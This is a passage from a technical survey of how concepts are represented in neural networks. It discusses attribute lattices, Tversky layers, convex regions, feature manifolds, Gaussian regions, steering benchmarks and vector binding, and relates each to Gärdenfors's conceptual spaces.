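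Xiong gets such a table from a network by giving each attribute *m* a direction **d**ₘ and a threshold τₘ. A thing with activation **v** counts as having the attribute if **v** · **d**ₘ ≥ τₘ, so each attribute divides activation space in two along a flat boundary. A concept with several attributes is the region where all of their thresholds are met, so it has a classical definition and its region is convex.

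Xiong proves that the resulting concepts form a lattice, a hierarchy in which any two concepts have a most general concept below them (their meet) and a most specific one above them (their join). The proof does not depend on anything about language models, since any table of yes-or-no entries generates a lattice, even one filled in at random. Xiong notes that the result is standard once the table is fixed. The experiments therefore have to show that the network's table is sensible.

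Xiong took thousands of terms from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and had GPT-4o choose attributes and fill in which things have them. For animals this meant 7,342 things and 100 attributes. He found each direction from the averages **μ**₊ and **μ**₋ of the activations for things with and without the attribute:

**d** = (Σ₊ + Σ₋ + λ*I*)⁻¹(**μ**₊ − **μ**₋)

The matrices Σ₊ and Σ₋ describe how the activations in each group spread out, so the formula gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot within the groups. The small constant λ keeps the calculation stable. The threshold lies halfway between the two groups.

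He tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on recovering the table of attributes and on working out which concepts fall under which. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases the method finds. Each range covers the three models, and the last column gives the scores for a simpler method that uses average activations.

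| Domain | Attributes | Hierarchy | Hierarchy, simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 82–83 | 72–77 | 63–67 |
| Plants | 82–83 | 57–71 | 61–64 |
| Food | 78–80 | 62–76 | 51–56 |
| Events | 70–72 | 62–68 | 55–59 |
| Cognition | 74–75 | 61–70 | 53–57 |

Random baselines scored about 45 to 50 on attributes. The directions are clearly informative, and they did better than the simpler method in every case except the plant hierarchy in Mistral. Larger Llama models improved mainly on events and cognition.

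The measure of inclusion is harder to interpret. To decide whether *dog* falls under *animal*, Xiong averages how strongly dogs have each attribute, giving more weight to attributes that are strong for animals. But he first scales each concept's vector of attribute values to length 1. With 100 equal attributes, each value is then 0.1, and a concept scores only about 0.52 for inclusion in itself. The score can rank candidates, but it is not a degree of inclusion in the ordinary sense.

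The method also seems to combine concepts incorrectly. The meet of "green things" and "sour things" should have both attributes, so its value for each attribute should be the larger of the two concepts' values. The published formula takes the smaller value for the meet and the larger for the join, which is backwards for attributes. The examples look odd too, as the terms for the meet of *cat* and *lion* include "kitten" and "tiger". Neither is both a domestic cat and a lion, and they look more like neighbours of the two words.

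Xiong acknowledges that concepts with a cyclic structure, such as the months, may not fit straight directions. A more basic limit is that GPT-4o supplied the labels and the method then searched for directions that matched them. Success therefore shows only that a linear calculation can recover the table from the activations. It would take an intervention to determine whether the models use these directions when they answer questions about animals.

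### Tversky's rule as a network layer

A sparse autoencoder leaves the original network unchanged. Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning (2025), in *Tversky Neural Networks*, instead built a feature list and Tversky's contrast model into the network itself. An ordinary final layer takes the dot product of an activation with one stored vector for each possible answer, and they regard these vectors as prototypes. Dot products and cosine similarities are symmetric, so Canada is exactly as similar to the USA as the USA is to Canada. A 2026 conference poster by Doumbouya and colleagues uses this pair to show that Tversky's rule can give different similarities in the two directions.

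The obstacle was that membership in a set is all-or-nothing, while training needs quantities it can adjust gradually. Their layer learns feature vectors **f**ₖ. An object with activation **x** has feature *k* if **x** · **f**ₖ is positive, and the size of the dot product measures how much of the feature it has. The layer adds up these amounts over the features that two objects share and over those that only one has, then puts the totals into Tversky's formula with learned values of θ, α and β.

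Suppose *a* has amounts of 3 and −2 for two features, and *b* has 2 and 5. They share only the first feature, and one way to measure the overlap is to multiply their amounts of it, which gives 6. Only *b* has the second feature, with an amount of 5. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the similarity of *a* to *b* is 6 − 0.25 × 5 = 4.75, and the similarity of *b* to *a* is 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 3.5.

One such layer can also learn a category whose members have one of two properties but not both, which a single weighted sum cannot do. With invented numbers, let the feature vectors be (1, −2) and (−2, 1), the prototype for "yes" (−1, −1) and the prototype for "no" (1, 1). "Yes" then has both features and "no" has neither:

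| Input | Features it has | Similarity to "yes" | Similarity to "no" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | None | −0.5 | 0 | No |
| (1, 0) | First | 0.75 | −0.5 | Yes |
| (0, 1) | Second | 0.75 | −0.5 | Yes |
| (1, 1) | None | −0.5 | 0 | No |

The solution works because the first feature amounts to "the first property without the second", and the second feature to the reverse. Ordinary networks solve the same problem with an extra layer. Training succeeded in about 30% of more than 11,000 runs with various settings, and in 53% of runs that used the best way of combining shared and distinctive features.

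Results on larger tasks were mixed. Doumbouya and colleagues replaced the final layer of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, with a Tversky layer and tested it on photographs of birds. When they trained only the new layer, accuracy rose from 36.0% to 44.9%, though the Tversky version had more parameters. When they fine-tuned the whole pretrained network, accuracy was nearly the same (83.7% against 83.6%). For training from scratch, the preprint reports 65.7% against 61.3%, but the 2026 conference version of *Tversky Neural Networks* reports a gain of only 2.36 percentage points.

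A version of GPT-2 with Tversky layers used 34.8% fewer parameters and predicted text better when trained from scratch, lowering perplexity (a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token) from 136.0 to 125.9. In one comparison starting from the released GPT-2 weights, it did slightly worse. The preprint gives no error bars for these larger networks, so the small differences are weak evidence.

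None of these tests measured whether the layers' similarity scores match people's judgments. In an example from the bird task, the trained layer gave more weight to the photograph's distinctive features than to the prototype's (α greater than β), as Tversky would expect if the photograph is being compared to the prototype. This is suggestive, but a comparison can be asymmetric without following his rule. Language models compare tokens by multiplying one by a "query" matrix and the other by a "key" matrix, then taking the dot product. Swapping the tokens usually changes the result, so cosine similarity, which is symmetric, is not a good model of every comparison a network makes.

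A Tversky layer is designed to store a bank of features and calculate with it, but training doesn't give the features names. For handwritten digits, Doumbouya and colleagues had the network learn its features and prototypes as images so that people could look at them, and many resemble pen strokes. The prototype for 7 combines a serif at the upper left with a bar through the middle, though a single handwritten 7 need not have both. Their evidence that the features are recognizable is the pictures themselves. A fairer test would ask people who had not seen the labels to say what each picture shows.

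## Regions and manifolds in neural networks

A list of dictionary features leaves out the angles between the features' directions, so some researchers look for concepts in the geometry of activation space. They treat a concept as a region, as Gärdenfors does, or as a manifold, meaning a curved, low-dimensional surface or line on which the concept's activations appear to lie. Much of this work supports the idea that networks arrange concepts geometrically, but less of it addresses Gärdenfors's specific claims that natural concepts are convex regions and that quality dimensions form separate domains.

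### Is an activation space a conceptual space?

The dimensions of a conceptual space are qualities such as sourness, but the axes of an activation space need not correspond to any quality. Suppose one layer of a network stores a fruit's greenness and sourness as two numbers, and the next layer first takes weighted sums of them. We could store their sum and difference instead and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate. The network would produce the same outputs, but neither stored number would measure greenness or sourness alone.

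Distances can change too. On greenness and sourness alone, our unripe lemon is at (7, 8), the ripe lemon at (2, 8) and the lime at (8, 9). The unripe lemon is 1.4 from the lime and 5 from the ripe lemon. If the layer multiplied sourness by ten and the next layer divided it by ten, the lime would be about 10 away and the ripe lemon still 5. The network's output would be the same for every fruit, but the unripe lemon's nearest neighbour would be the ripe lemon instead of the lime. Anyone who measures distances between activations therefore needs some evidence that the network uses those distances.

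*On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) proves that a convex region stays convex under any invertible linear change of coordinates. Such a change keeps straight lines straight, and a fruit halfway between two others stays halfway between them. Researchers can therefore test for Euclidean convexity without knowing the right scale for each dimension. City-block convexity, which suits comparisons across domains, depends on the axes, so researchers would have to find the axes before testing for it.

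Networks also add the representations of different concepts together, whereas a conceptual space keeps its domains separate. In a language model, the activation for the word "lemon" may also encode the word's grammatical role and the topic of the sentence, so two activations for "lemon" can be far apart for reasons unrelated to lemons.

### Convex regions in five kinds of network

In a 2025 paper in *Nature Communications*, Tětková and colleagues asked whether the classes networks learn form convex regions. To measure Euclidean convexity, they took pairs of inputs that a network put in the same class and chose ten evenly spaced points on the line between their activations at one layer. They then ran the rest of the network from each point. The score is the share of points that the network still put in that class.

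Their second measure follows the shape of the data. They joined each activation to its ten nearest neighbours and found the shortest path through this graph between two members of a class. The score is the share of intermediate activations on the path that belong to the class.

The measures can give different results. Suppose a network places the seven days of the week evenly round a circle. A straight line can separate Saturday and Sunday from the other five days, so "weekday" can be a convex region of the plane. But the shortest route along the circle from Friday to Monday runs through the weekend. If we join each day only to its two neighbours, nine of the ten pairs of weekdays score 1 and the pair Friday and Monday scores 0, so the average is 0.9.

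Tětková and colleagues tested networks pretrained on unlabelled data. They trained only a new final layer to predict the classes, and separately fine-tuned most or all of the network on the same classes.

| Data | Classes | Accuracy, final layer only | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,000 kinds of object | 47% | 84% |
| Wrist movements | 4 levels of activity | 72% | 77% |
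| Speech | 10 digits | 64% | 99.9% |
| Newsgroup posts | 20 topics | 60% | 69% |
| Blood cells | 8 types | 85% | 94% |

In all five domains, the classes were more convex than randomly labelled classes would be, and fine-tuning generally increased their convexity. For wrist movements, the Euclidean convexity score before fine-tuning rose from about 80% in the first layer to 100% in the last.

The 100% convexity in the last layer follows from the networks' design. They end with a softmax, which turns a score for each class into a probability, and each score is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations. Each score changes at a constant rate along a straight line between two points, so a class that scores highest at both ends also scores highest everywhere between them. The same would be true if we trained the final layer to put lemons and motorcycles in one class, so convexity there is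 not evidence that a concept is natural.

The earlier layers provide better evidence because the layers after them could in principle pick out regions of any shape. But random labels are a weak comparison, because even naming systems that nobody uses scored highly on convexity in the colour survey. A stricter test would compare ordinary classes with odd ones, such as a class containing both dogs and teapots, in the middle layers of the same network.

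Gärdenfors also argues that convex concepts are easier to learn. Tětková and colleagues found that classes with more convex regions before fine-tuning tended to have higher recall (the share of a class's members that the network identifies) afterwards. The correlations were 0.24 for Euclidean convexity and 0.22 for graph convexity, so either measure accounts for about 5% of the variation in recall, though the researchers call the association strong. The correlations pool all five domains, so they may partly reflect differences between easy and hard domains. Fine-tuning also used thousands of labelled examples in most domains, whereas Gärdenfors's argument is about learning from a few. The study gives moderate support to the claim that networks' classes are roughly convex, and much weaker support to the claim that convexity helps networks learn.

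### A circle covered by dictionary features

Regions suit concepts that sort things into classes, but some concepts have values that shade into one another or repeat in a cycle. Bhalla and colleagues model an activation as a sum with one term for each such concept present:

**h** = *f*₁(*m*₁) + *f*₂(*m*₂) + …

Each *m*ᵢ is a position on the manifold for concept *i*, and *f*ᵢ turns that position into a vector. For a sentence about a cold Tuesday, the sum might include a point on a line of temperatures and a point on a circle of days. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, the model reduces to a sum of directions, as in the linear representation hypothesis.

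The model resembles Gärdenfors's division of a space into domains, since each manifold has its own coordinates. But manifolds, like directions, can be in superposition, so a change in the represented temperature could affect which day the network decodes.

A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few straight directions, has to approximate a curve piece by piece. Suppose the days lie evenly round a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0° and Tuesday at 51°. Four dictionary features can reproduce every day exactly, with at most two of them active at once:

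| Direction of dictionary feature | Days on which it is active |
|---|---|
| 0° | Sunday, Monday, Tuesday |
| 90° | Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday |
| 180° | Wednesday, Thursday, Friday, Saturday |
| 270° | Friday, Saturday, Sunday |

Someone who labels these features one at a time finds four overlapping groups of days but no sign that the days form a cycle. Steering is also awkward, because adding the 0° feature to Tuesday's activation at a strength of 1 moves it to the angle midway between Monday and Tuesday, but at a distance of 1.8 from the centre, well outside the circle.

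Bhalla and colleagues say that a dictionary captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of dictionary features represents all of it, and tiles the manifold if different features cover different parts. They call the tiling "shattering" when the parts hardly overlap, and "dilution" when many features overlap and no small group represents the whole manifold.

The sparsity penalty encourages tiling. Two perpendicular features could capture the circle if a constant shift kept both of their strengths positive, but both would then be active nearly all the time. With *n* evenly spaced features and no shift, the cheapest exact sum for each point uses the two nearest directions. If δ is the angle between neighbouring directions in radians, the average total strength is 2 tan(δ/2)/δ:

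| Dictionary features on the circle | Average total strength |
|---|---|
| 2, with a shift | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 1.01 |

A real encoder can only approximate these ideal values, but the values agree with an experiment by Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. They trained autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 dictionary features on points from a circle, and found that the larger dictionaries tiled the circle more finely and slightly reduced the loss.

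### When tiling crowds out rarer concepts

Small reductions in loss can matter if the manifold is common. Suppose one activation in a hundred represents a day, the penalty has a weight of 0.1, and the dictionary already has eight features for days. Adding sixteen more lowers the average loss by 0.1 × (1.055 − 1.006) × 0.01, or about 0.000003 for each new feature. A feature for a missing concept with a strength of 1 lowers the loss by 0.9 each time the concept occurs. If that concept occurs in fewer than about one activation in 300,000, each new day feature lowers the autoencoder's average loss more than a feature for the concept would.

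Michaud and colleagues worked out when this becomes a serious problem. They assumed that the frequency of the *i*th most common concept is proportional to *i*⁻⁽¹⁺ᵃ⁾, and that the loss on a manifold with *n* dictionary features is proportional to *n*⁻ᵇ. If *b* is greater than *a*, the number of concepts the dictionary represents grows in proportion to the dictionary's size. If *b* is smaller, that number grows only in proportion to the size raised to the power (1 + *b*)/(1 + *a*). With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.2, a dictionary ten times as large represents only 6.3 times as many concepts. In one simulation, so many features were used on a single common manifold that a dictionary of 100 million features represented only 3 million concepts.

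The calculation assumes that each dictionary feature serves one concept and that different concepts occupy perpendicular subspaces. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real networks violate both assumptions. Their results were more encouraging when they let the points vary in distance from the centre, because the autoencoders stopped tiling and the loss levelled off early. Activations may well vary this way, since a text can suggest a day strongly or weakly. They leave open whether crowding out happens in practice, because nobody knows the true frequencies of concepts or the shapes of their manifolds.

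### Manifolds in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues looked for manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B by giving it sets of prompts that differed mainly in one value, such as the day or the temperature. They recorded the activations at layer 19 and applied principal component analysis to each set. Temperatures and ages formed lines, days formed a circle, and years formed a helix. Colours, which the prompts gave as numerical codes, formed a bowl, with hue varying around it and lightness varying along another dimension.

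The circular hue dimension matches the colour domain in Gärdenfors's theory well, which is striking in a model trained on text. The other shapes support the more general idea that concepts are represented geometrically. Bhalla and colleagues describe the word "manifold" as partly a convention and partly a hope. Prompts that vary in only one respect may produce a much tidier shape than ordinary text does.

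They then steered the model to test whether it used these shapes. They computed the average activation for each day, moved in small steps from one average to the next, and added the corresponding change to the activation for a fixed prompt. As they moved from Wednesday to Thursday, the probability of the model naming each day changed smoothly. Similar steps along the temperature line changed which words the model was likely to use, from "freezing" to "burning".

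Smoothness alone is weak evidence, because a network's calculations are continuous and small changes in an activation usually cause small changes in the output. It matters more that the outputs followed the order of the concept's values. A further test would compare the straight line between two days with the route round the circle. On our circle of days, the straight line from Monday to Thursday has its midpoint only 0.22 from the centre, where there is no day, while the route round the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. If only the route round the circle made the model name the days in between, this would be good evidence that betweenness follows the curve. That result would challenge a theory that measures betweenness along straight lines in activation space, though Gärdenfors could treat the circle itself as the domain, as he does with hue.

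Bhalla and colleagues also tested how dictionaries capture manifolds. They first made artificial 128-dimensional activations, each the sum of points from a few of 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. TopK autoencoders captured the manifolds best with about four dictionary features active at a time. Using fewer active features shattered the manifolds, and using more diluted them.

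Five types of autoencoder were trained for Llama on 500 million tokens, and none captured the manifolds compactly. Reconstructing a manifold well took many more dictionary features than the manifold had dimensions, which suggests dilution. In most of the dictionaries, some features represented a year's last digit, becoming active every ten years, and others represented the decade. For days, different features covered different parts of the circle.

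Dictionary features for the same manifold can point in different directions, so grouping them by cosine similarity can fail. The 0° and 180° features on our circle point in opposite directions and are never active together, but both belong to the concept of days. Bhalla and colleagues looked for dependence between features with an Ising model, which physicists use to describe how neighbouring magnets influence each other. The model assigns each pair of features a number called a coupling, which is positive if they tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after accounting for the other features. Strong couplings of either sign can indicate a shared manifold.

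The method recovered known groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. In a small test with three dictionary features from each of three manifolds, the couplings separated the groups well and cosine similarity did not. Bhalla and colleagues themselves call grouping features after training a workaround.

Their comparison of different dictionaries is more encouraging. Individual features matched poorly across dictionaries, but the positions that each dictionary gave to points along a given manifold were very similar. This fits the earlier finding that unstable features from different dictionaries divide roughly the same subspace in different ways.

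### Gaussian regions with local axes

An interpreter can also start with regions and describe what varies inside each one. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, model activation space as a collection of Gaussians, which are bell-shaped clouds that thin out away from a centre. Each Gaussian has a centre **μ** and a few local axes, the columns of a matrix *W*. An activation that belongs to it is approximately

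**h** ≈ **μ** + *W***z**

where **z** gives the activation's position along the local axes.

Our unripe lemon is at (0, 7) on ripeness and greenness, and the ripe one is at (10, 2). A region for *lemon* could have its centre at (5, 4.5) and one local axis, (10, −5). The unripe lemon is then the centre minus half the axis, and the ripe lemon is the centre plus half of it. The axis represents how lemons become less green as they ripen, which a single box could not do. It applies only to lemons, so the region for *orange* can have a different axis.

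A region with a centre resembles one of Gärdenfors's concepts with its prototype, but the regions in this model need not be convex. Suppose that, on one dimension, a narrow Gaussian and a broad one have the same centre and equal weight, and the broad one has three times the standard deviation. The narrow one is more likely to have produced any activation within about 1.6 of its standard deviations from the centre. The broad one is more likely to have produced any activation further out on either side, so its region has a gap in the middle. This is another form of Hernández-Conde's objection about dogs and foxes, since each region has its own measure of distance.

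Shafran and colleagues trained twelve of these models on activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, with up to about 32,000 regions and ten axes per region. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National", whose axes separated sports leagues from government committees. Others covered broad themes such as films or emotions. To test whether neighbouring regions had related meanings, they had a language model compare each of 670 regions with its three nearest neighbours. It judged that 61% shared a theme with at least one neighbour and 20% with all three. Closeness between centres is therefore a partial guide to related meaning.

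They also compared the interpretability of regions and sparse autoencoder features, using 50 activations for each method. Weighted by length, interpretable parts made up 96% of a description using regions and 29% of one using autoencoder features. The gap is probably overstated, because the tests were different. For local positions, people judged whether an activation's nearest neighbours shared a concept that distant members of the region lacked. For autoencoder features, a language model judged whether an existing automatic description fitted the context. A region also describes an activation in two parts, a centre and an offset, so fewer parts could fail.

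Tests that change the activations are more informative. In one set, researchers try to change a single fact in the model's answers, such as a city's continent, and leave related facts alone. In another, they try to change which option the model picks in a multiple-choice question. Gaussian regions beat dictionary features in all eight comparisons, by about 4 to 15 percentage points, but a method trained on labelled examples did best in six of them. Shafran and colleagues trained the regions on the benchmark's own data but took the dictionary scores from earlier work, so the training data may explain some of the regions' advantage.

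For Gemma, the centres alone were enough for continents, languages and countries, but leaving out the local axes reduced accuracy on the multiple-choice task from 80% to 39%. A list of prototypes would therefore miss some of what the model uses.

To steer a model, Shafran and colleagues moved an activation partway towards a region's centre instead of adding a direction to it. They scored the resulting text on both fluency and how well it expressed the concept. The median score was about twice as high as for dictionary features in Gemma, and a third higher at one of the two Llama layers but not at the other. Telling the model to discuss the concept worked better than either method.

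### Directions, flat subspaces and prompts

Most steering experiments concern concepts with two states, such as refusing a request or complying. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for concepts with many instances: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. The paper compares ten ways of locating a concept in four models, using activations from just before the model would produce a word such as "lion".

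Five of the methods find an affine subspace, a flat surface that need not pass through the origin:

**h** = **b** + *q*₁**d**₁ + *q*₂**d**₂ + …

The offset **b** is the average activation for the concept, and the directions **d** describe how its instances vary. Our two lemons, plotted by greenness and sourness, lie on the line (0, 8) + *q*(1, 0). The offset represents the sourness of lemons, and the direction allows their greenness to vary. Without the offset, every point on the line would have a sourness of zero.

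To test a method, Appapogu and colleagues drew random points from the shape it had found and moved the model's activation towards each one while the model answered an unrelated request. A language model scored the answers on whether they expressed the concept, read fluently and followed the request. A fourth score measured how much of the concept the answers covered, so a shape for *animal* that produced only dogs would do badly. The benchmark combines these into one score from 0 to 2:

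| Method | All concepts, Gemma 3 1B | Days, Gemma 3 27B | Days, Llama 3.1 8B | Days, Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |
| One direction (difference in averages) | 1.04 | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| Dictionary features | 0.99 | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
| One Gaussian region | 1.40 | 1.51 | 0.32 | 1.55 |
| Affine subspaces (range of five methods) | 1.54–1.59 | 1.76–1.84 | 1.75–1.81 | 1.70–1.72 |
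| Curve through all the days | – | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |

Affine subspaces scored clearly higher than single directions. In Gemma 3 1B, most of the gap came from the concept score, where the direction in the table scored 0.63 and the affine subspaces at least 1.50. Less came from the diversity score, which might be expected to favour affine subspaces because a line has less room for variety than a plane. The procedure may also have disadvantaged directions. Researchers usually add a direction to an activation, but this experiment moved the activation towards a point on a line through the origin. Appapogu and colleagues report that adding the direction made the answers less varied.

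Much of the advantage came from the offset. In Gemma 3 1B, points scattered in random directions around the average scored 1.39, close to the affine subspaces and well above the single directions. Appapogu and colleagues suggest that this may indirectly support a view of concepts as prototypes, but they base this on their smallest model. In the other three, randomly scattered points did much worse, so the directions of variation also mattered.

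The results for days are mixed evidence for curved manifolds. The curve did best in Gemma 3 27B and about as well as the affine subspaces in Qwen. In Llama it did worse than all five affine subspaces, although Bhalla and colleagues had found a circle of days at the same layer of a Llama 3.1 8B model. A flat surface that contains the circle may be good enough for steering. The poor score for one Gaussian region in Llama is weaker evidence against regions than it seems, because Shafran and colleagues found that a concept often extends over several neighbouring regions.

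No method consistently beat prompting, which was weak in the smallest model but strong in the larger ones. So prompting is usually the better choice for someone who only wants a model to mention animals. This is not evidence against affine subspaces as descriptions of what a model represents, because a prompt can work even if we learn nothing from it about the activations it produces.

The affine subspaces also led the models to name many animals and plants that were not among the examples. Gärdenfors would expect this if the points around known animals also represent animals, but a single direction had the same effect to a lesser degree. The subspaces' success supports a geometric description with more than one dimension. It does not test whether *animal* has a convex boundary, because an affine subspace is convex by definition and has no edges.

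### Context moves each concept differently

The activation for a word depends on the words around it, although so far we have treated a concept's place in activation space as fixed. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured this dependence in 23 models from six families, with between 0.4 and 32 billion parameters. They placed about a thousand words in a neutral prompt and in five others, each drawing attention to one of the following: the word's category, sensory properties, typical situations, emotional associations or general knowledge. The displacement of a word is its activation in one of the five prompts minus its activation in the neutral one.

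The displacements differed between concepts, so a context does not simply add the same vector to every concept. The direction that explained the most variation among the displacements accounted for only 7% to 15% of it. Words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move less (correlations of −0.22 to −0.32), and concrete words varied less in direction than abstract ones (−0.21 to −0.41). These correlations are modest but recurred in the four models for which Hu and colleagues give details, at each of the three depths they examined.

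Gärdenfors explains context effects as changes in the weights of dimensions, which would also move each concept differently. Suppose a context doubles the weight of greenness and halves that of sourness. The ripe lemon moves from (2, 8) to (4, 4), a displacement of (2, −4), while the lime moves from (8, 9) to (16, 4.5), or (8, −4.5). Unequal displacements therefore count against adding one vector for each context, but not against reweighting. To test his account, researchers could fit one set of weights for each context on some words and check whether it predicts the displacements of others.

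Hu and colleagues also asked whether different models move concepts in similar ways. For a held-out word, they found the words with the most similar displacements in one model, then averaged those words' displacements in a second model. This average predicted the held-out word's displacement in the second model better than chance. Agreement with the most capable model, Qwen2.5 32B, correlated more strongly with a model's score on a general knowledge test (0.78) than with its size (0.31). Hu and colleagues note that capable models may also have had better training data.

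The result suggests that models share relations between concepts even when their coordinates differ. This is good evidence for geometric accounts of concepts, but it does not favour conceptual spaces over other such accounts, because relations among displacements can match across models even if their spaces have no separate domains, meaningful metric or convex regions.

### Extracting a conceptual space

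None of the methods above recovers every part of a conceptual space from a language model. The broader aim of describing vector representations semantically dates back to at least 2019, when *From Shallow to Deep Interactions Between Knowledge Representation, Reasoning and Machine Learning* (Amel, 2019), a survey by a French working group under a shared pen name, listed it among the places where work on reasoning and work on learning could meet.

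Researchers have made the most progress on dimensions. Kozlowski and Boutyline's semantic axes matched people's ratings fairly well on some scales. For images, Tětková and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Bechberger and Kühnberger, who found good agreement between a space of shapes based on people's similarity judgements and the shape representations that networks had learned. They did not test whether the regions for objects were convex. In both cases the researchers chose the kind of dimension in advance, so neither result shows that the networks would divide up the world the same way without that guidance.

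There is also some evidence about what distance on a manifold means. Bhalla and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Karkada and colleagues, according to which the shape of a manifold reflects uncertainty between the values of a concept. If a model is often uncertain between Tuesday and Wednesday but seldom between Tuesday and Saturday, Tuesday should be closer to Wednesday than to Saturday. Distance would then have a meaning similar to the one it has in Shepard's theory of generalization.

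Domains are the least tested part of Gärdenfors's theory, which predicts that a network should represent hue, saturation and brightness together but size separately. Researchers could change a fruit's hue by steering and check whether the model's answers about its size stay the same. They could also ask the model to compare fruits that differ in colour and size, and check whether its answers fit Euclidean distance within colour and city-block distance across the two domains. In the first test, the answers about size may change, given the side effects of steering that Kozlowski and Boutyline found. But hue and size would be a fairer pair to test because, unlike beauty and softness, they vary independently in many objects.

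## Frames in neural networks: binding values to attributes

Dictionary features and regions of activation space describe which properties a network represents, but not which thing has which property. A frame records this with arcs that connect each value to an attribute and each attribute to a thing. Binding means recording these connections. A network must bind using vectors, and the simplest way to combine vectors, adding them, loses the connections.

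### What a sum loses

Suppose a network represents red as (2, 1), blue as (1, 2), square as (3, 0) and circle as (0, 3), and represents a scene by adding the vectors for everything in it. A red square with a blue circle gives

(2, 1) + (3, 0) + (1, 2) + (0, 3) = (6, 6)

A blue square with a red circle also gives (6, 6), because the order of addition makes no difference. Longer vectors would not help, and no later calculation could determine from the total which pair of objects produced it.

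Some early networks avoided the problem by giving every slot its own units. NETtalk, which learned to pronounce written English, had seven groups of input units, one for each of seven neighbouring letters. This works if the designer knows the slots in advance, but a bowl of fruit would need a slot for each fruit, and it can hold any number. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that the way networks represent things makes them inadequate as models of thought. Smolensky replied in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990).

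### Multiplying values by roles

Smolensky represents each role by a vector too, and binds a value to a role by multiplying every number in one by every number in the other. The result is called a tensor product. Let the role "colour of the square" be (1, 1) and the role "colour of the circle" be (1, −1):

| Binding | Value | Role | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The square is red | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 2, 1, 1) |
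| The circle is blue | (1, 2) | (1, −1) | (1, −1, 2, −2) |
| **Red square, blue circle** | | | **(3, 1, 3, −1)** |
| The square is blue | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 2, 2) |
| The circle is red | (2, 1) | (1, −1) | (2, −2, 1, −1) |
| **Blue square, red circle** | | | **(3, −1, 3, 1)** |

The totals now differ, although we still add the bindings together. To find the square's colour in the first scene, we split the total into (3, 1) and (3, −1), take the dot product of each pair with the role (1, 1), and divide by 2, the role's squared length. This gives (2, 1), which is red. The blue circle does not interfere because the two roles are perpendicular.

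The roles have to identify the thing as well as the attribute. If the only roles were COLOUR and SHAPE, both scenes would bind red and blue to COLOUR and square and circle to SHAPE, so their totals would be equal again. Likewise, in Smolensky's example of the strings *ax*, *bx*, *ay* and *by*, if the roles are "first letter" and "second letter", *ax* plus *by* has the same total as *ay* plus *bx*.

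Smolensky also allows repeated multiplication, which can represent the nested parts of a frame. Part of the frame for our unripe lemon would be

green × COLOUR × PEEL + sour × TASTE × FLESH

where × stands for the tensor product. If we added the colour of the flesh, it would use the same COLOUR vector as the peel, whereas a conceptual space needs a copy of the colour domain for each part. The disadvantage of tensor products is their size. If every vector has 10 numbers, a value bound to one role takes 100 and a value bound to two takes 1,000.

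### The case for vectors

In 2024 Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues argued in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors* that vectors alone can do everything psychologists have required of concepts. Distances between vectors can explain similarity and typicality. Binding operations can combine vectors into lists, trees and graphs, and therefore into frames. Language models contain vectors that support definitions, analogies and categories invented on the spot, such as presents for someone who has published a book.

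The argument assumes that a vector gets its meaning from what a system does with it. Piantadosi and colleagues compare this to storing fractions as pairs of whole numbers. The pair (1, 2) represents a half only because of how a program uses it, such as by adding pairs with the rule (*a*, *b*) + (*c*, *d*) = (*ad* + *cb*, *bd*). Under this rule, (1, 2) and (1, 3) add to (5, 6), just as 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6. Similarly, a vector could represent a frame if the network's calculations on it matched what one would do with a frame.

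They describe a family of methods called vector symbolic architectures, some of which are more compact than tensor products. One method binds two vectors by multiplying only the numbers in matching positions, so the result is no longer than the originals. Suppose we give *green*, *yellow*, *lemon* and *lime* random vectors of 1,000 numbers, each either 1 or −1, and store

**y** = green ⊙ lemon + yellow ⊙ lime

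where ⊙ is the position-by-position product. Multiplying **y** by *lemon* in the same way gives *green* plus noise, because each number in *lemon* multiplied by itself is 1. The dot product of the result with *green* is about 1,000, while for other colours it is typically within about 45 of zero. If we stored 100 bindings in **y**, the typical noise would grow to about 316, and mistakes would become common with many colours to choose from.

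Piantadosi and colleagues make a good case that a vector format does not rule out frames, but the choice of binding operation matters. They are careless about this when they suggest that binding *cause* to its arguments could be as simple as adding the vectors. "The lightning caused the fire" and "the fire caused the lightning" would then get the same vector, unless the vectors for lightning and fire already encoded which was the cause.

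Another difficulty, which they acknowledge, is combining binding with similarity. Many of these methods use random vectors because they are nearly perpendicular and so easy to tell apart, but similar concepts need vectors that point in similar directions. Critics have also objected that tensor products give the wrong similarities between combinations. We can see how this might happen from the dot product of two bindings:

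(**f** × **r**) · (**f**′ × **r**′) = (**f** · **f**′)(**r** · **r**′)

If the roles are perpendicular, the result is zero even when the values are identical. If the vectors for red and blue were perpendicular too, a red square with a blue circle would have zero similarity to a blue square with a red circle, although both scenes contain the same colours. Letting the roles overlap would restore some similarity, but retrieving one colour would then bring in part of the other. Piantadosi and colleagues suggest that each task might use its own projection of a shared vector, which could help but has yet to be worked out.

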